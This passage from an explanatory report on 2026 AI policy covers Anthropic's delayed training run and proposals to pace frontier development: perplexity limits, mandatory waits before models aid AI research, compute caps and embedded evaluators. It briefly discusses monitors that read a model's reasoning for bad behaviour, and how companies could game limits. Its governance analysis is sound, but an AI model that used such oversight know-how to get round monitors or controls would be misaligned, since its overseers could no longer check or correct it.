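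| Use of each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training, as a trial | The 14 days run out, unless Anthropic lengthens the wait |

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* describes how Anthropic planned to use the extra weeks before training. The company was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security and monitoring, in addition to dozens it had moved earlier, many of them from the teams that train models. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

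Some of this work must be done before training to be fully effective. Anthropic was improving the next model's training data, and better data cannot help a model that has already finished pretraining. The company could still add monitoring later, but by then someone might have stolen the weights.

### Delaying before rivals agree to

Anthropic waited alone, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, although it had earlier said it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Amodei hopes such steps will start what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a responsible practice because it attracts recruits and customers. OpenAI's promise on evaluators is some evidence that this can happen. A company that has already accepted a delay is also more believable when it says others could manage one too.

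But Anthropic accepted the delay before any rival had agreed to follow. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead. A rival that also waited would restore that lead, so rivals would do better commercially to keep going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Early press accounts of Amodei's announcement mention no developer that matched the delay.

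Anthropic could instead have offered to wait twelve weeks if OpenAI and Google each waited six, which would have given its rivals something to gain by joining. As it stands, an extension depends on Anthropic's own progress, which makes sense for safety but gives competitors no reason to slow down. The announcement also came late, since most people learned only after November that training would not start that month. Anthropic had notified investors earlier, but only to warn them about risk, and that notice did not invite competitors to join.

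Legislators may have been a more realistic audience than rivals, since a law could make every developer wait. Johnson notes that the Democrats had just won a majority in the House of Representatives and that their House leader had promised to prioritize AI regulation.

### Rules that would bind every developer

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, described a way to link one company's pause to everyone else's before these incidents. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause related work and notify the other developers, who would also pause until they had adequate safeguards. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Because a failed test triggers the pause, the pause usually comes after much of the training. The main proposals of 2026 would restrict developers earlier, or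 limit how they could use a finished model to develop the next one.

#### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) measuring every developer's progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better predictions.

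The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open mathematics problems about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and the recent model about 47%. A model in the range that worries Pachocki would give it about 50%.

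Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they reach a specified milestone in monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Perplexity is attractive for an early agreement because a developer can track it during pretraining and stop before it crosses a limit, even if nobody yet knows what the model can do. But Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

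Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's −ln(p) values add up to 900. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens would score 0.90, while one that divides it into 1,200 would score 0.75 and look much closer to the limit without being any better. Developers could avoid this by scoring the same text per character instead of per token.

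The omission of everything after pretraining would be harder to fix. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. For example, a capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, and subtler tricks would be harder to spot. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then improve their models very quickly once it ended. The three still support the idea, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance,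 but Pachocki did not say who would do this.

#### Amodei's compulsory waits

Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could be used for research on future models. He also wanted companies to assess risks before training starts, and regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Regulators would then have a power over training runs that no outsider exercised in 2026.

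The waits would delay research by less than their full length, because developers could keep working with older models. If a new model made research 25% faster than its predecessor did, researchers could do in 72 days what would take 90 days with the older model, so a 90-day wait would set them back 18 days. Anthropic's 14-day trial would set it back less than three days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 45 days and seven days. The more AI is speeding up development, the more a wait would slow it, and that speedup is the danger Amodei wants to limit.

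He would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that nobody would check the officials and that large developers with many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

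#### Limits on compute and on risk

A week after the employees' letter of July 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several ways for the US to slow its own developers. The simplest is a temporary pause that would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Because their chips would earn money instead of standing idle, this would remove much of the usual cost of a training pause.

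To let some research continue, the government could reserve 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly everything from the safety share, so if they secretly used it to make models more capable, their competitors would get the results for free. Alternatively, the government could allow only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Nine months is about three times Amodei's longest standard wait.

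AI Futures Project would ideally have independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, with a legal maximum of perhaps 1% a month, which it acknowledges is an enormously high risk to permit. It warns that officials could use such subjective estimates to punish a company they dislike, a serious concern after the administration's disputes with Anthropic. A limit on compute or on a model's age leaves less room for favouritism because an auditor can check a share of chips or a date, though the auditor would still have to decide which work counted as AI research.

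### Competition law and China

Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a shared limit on training might count as such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Alaga and Schuett saw this as an obstacle in 2023. Amodei wants governments to help arrange the discussions and grant limited exemptions for safety cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A company that delays alone makes no agreement, but the twelve-week offer described above would come closer to one. If Congress imposed the wait, the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

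Altman suggested that discussing perplexity could further the White House accord, in which companies had agreed to develop common standards. The accord gives the companies an official reason to talk, but it is voluntary and does not provide the legal exemption Amodei asked for.

No American law would bind Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates are no more than 6 to 12 months behind American developers in most cases. AI Futures Project estimates the lead at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. On that estimate, the US has time for a limited slowdown but not an indefinite one. In the earlier example of a 90-day wait, a developer that trained three new frontier models in a year would lose 54 days.

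A slowdown could even increase the American lead if companies used it to protect their model weights. If a developer rushes ahead with poor security, a foreign thief may steal its best model soon after it is trained. This is a good argument for delaying a run to improve security, but a weaker one for delays that leave security unchanged.

### Whether the delay was a real sacrifice

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the announcement is mainly publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it was delaying a pretraining run "for more than a month", and the announcement presented the same delay as safety leadership eleven days after the shares began trading. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos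 5.2 on 9 November.

The October disclosure also supports Anthropic's account. Even the sceptical writer accepts that Anthropic was unlikely to risk misleading investors, so the company probably did move the run. Because the disclosure came in October, Anthropic did not invent the delay in late November to answer its employees or please new shareholders.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have waited for purely commercial reasons. The reason given in the filing was to prevent theft of the model's weights, a valuable asset that any company would want to protect. The run might also have been delayed because new computing clusters were not ready, and outsiders could not easily tell that apart from a safety decision. But a company interested only in speed would be less likely to move more than 100 people, including senior technical staff, to safety and security work.

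WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise does not show that investors liked the delay, because a major index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. But it gives no sign that investors thought a six-week delay would hurt the company badly.

Most likely, Anthropic accepted a real but tolerable delay that served both safety and its own interests, then used it to argue for a law. A longer delay, or one that let a rival overtake the company, would better show how much it would sacrifice.

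### What embedded evaluators can stop

Embedded evaluators could answer some of the sceptics' questions. Amodei wants them to verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. They would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

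Having an evaluator inside the company is a significant improvement on reading the company's own reports. Amodei admitted in September that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An inside evaluator could check when a run had started, whether staff had completed the promised security work, and whether a new model had helped with forbidden research during its 14-day wait.

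Thezvi reports, however, that developers have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. The missing material may be important, since evaluators cannot judge whether training methods are safe without seeing them. Anthropic also decides what counts as capabilities research, which its 14-day rule forbids, and what counts as safety research, which the rule allows, though many projects involve both.

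Amodei's description of the evaluators' role gives them no power to block a training run. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can give a bank orders. METR and the other evaluators can object privately or publish criticism that embarrasses the company and gives legislators a reason to act. Under Amodei's proposed law, a regulator could use their findings to stop a run. Without such a law, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it is ready to start training, even if its evaluators disagree.
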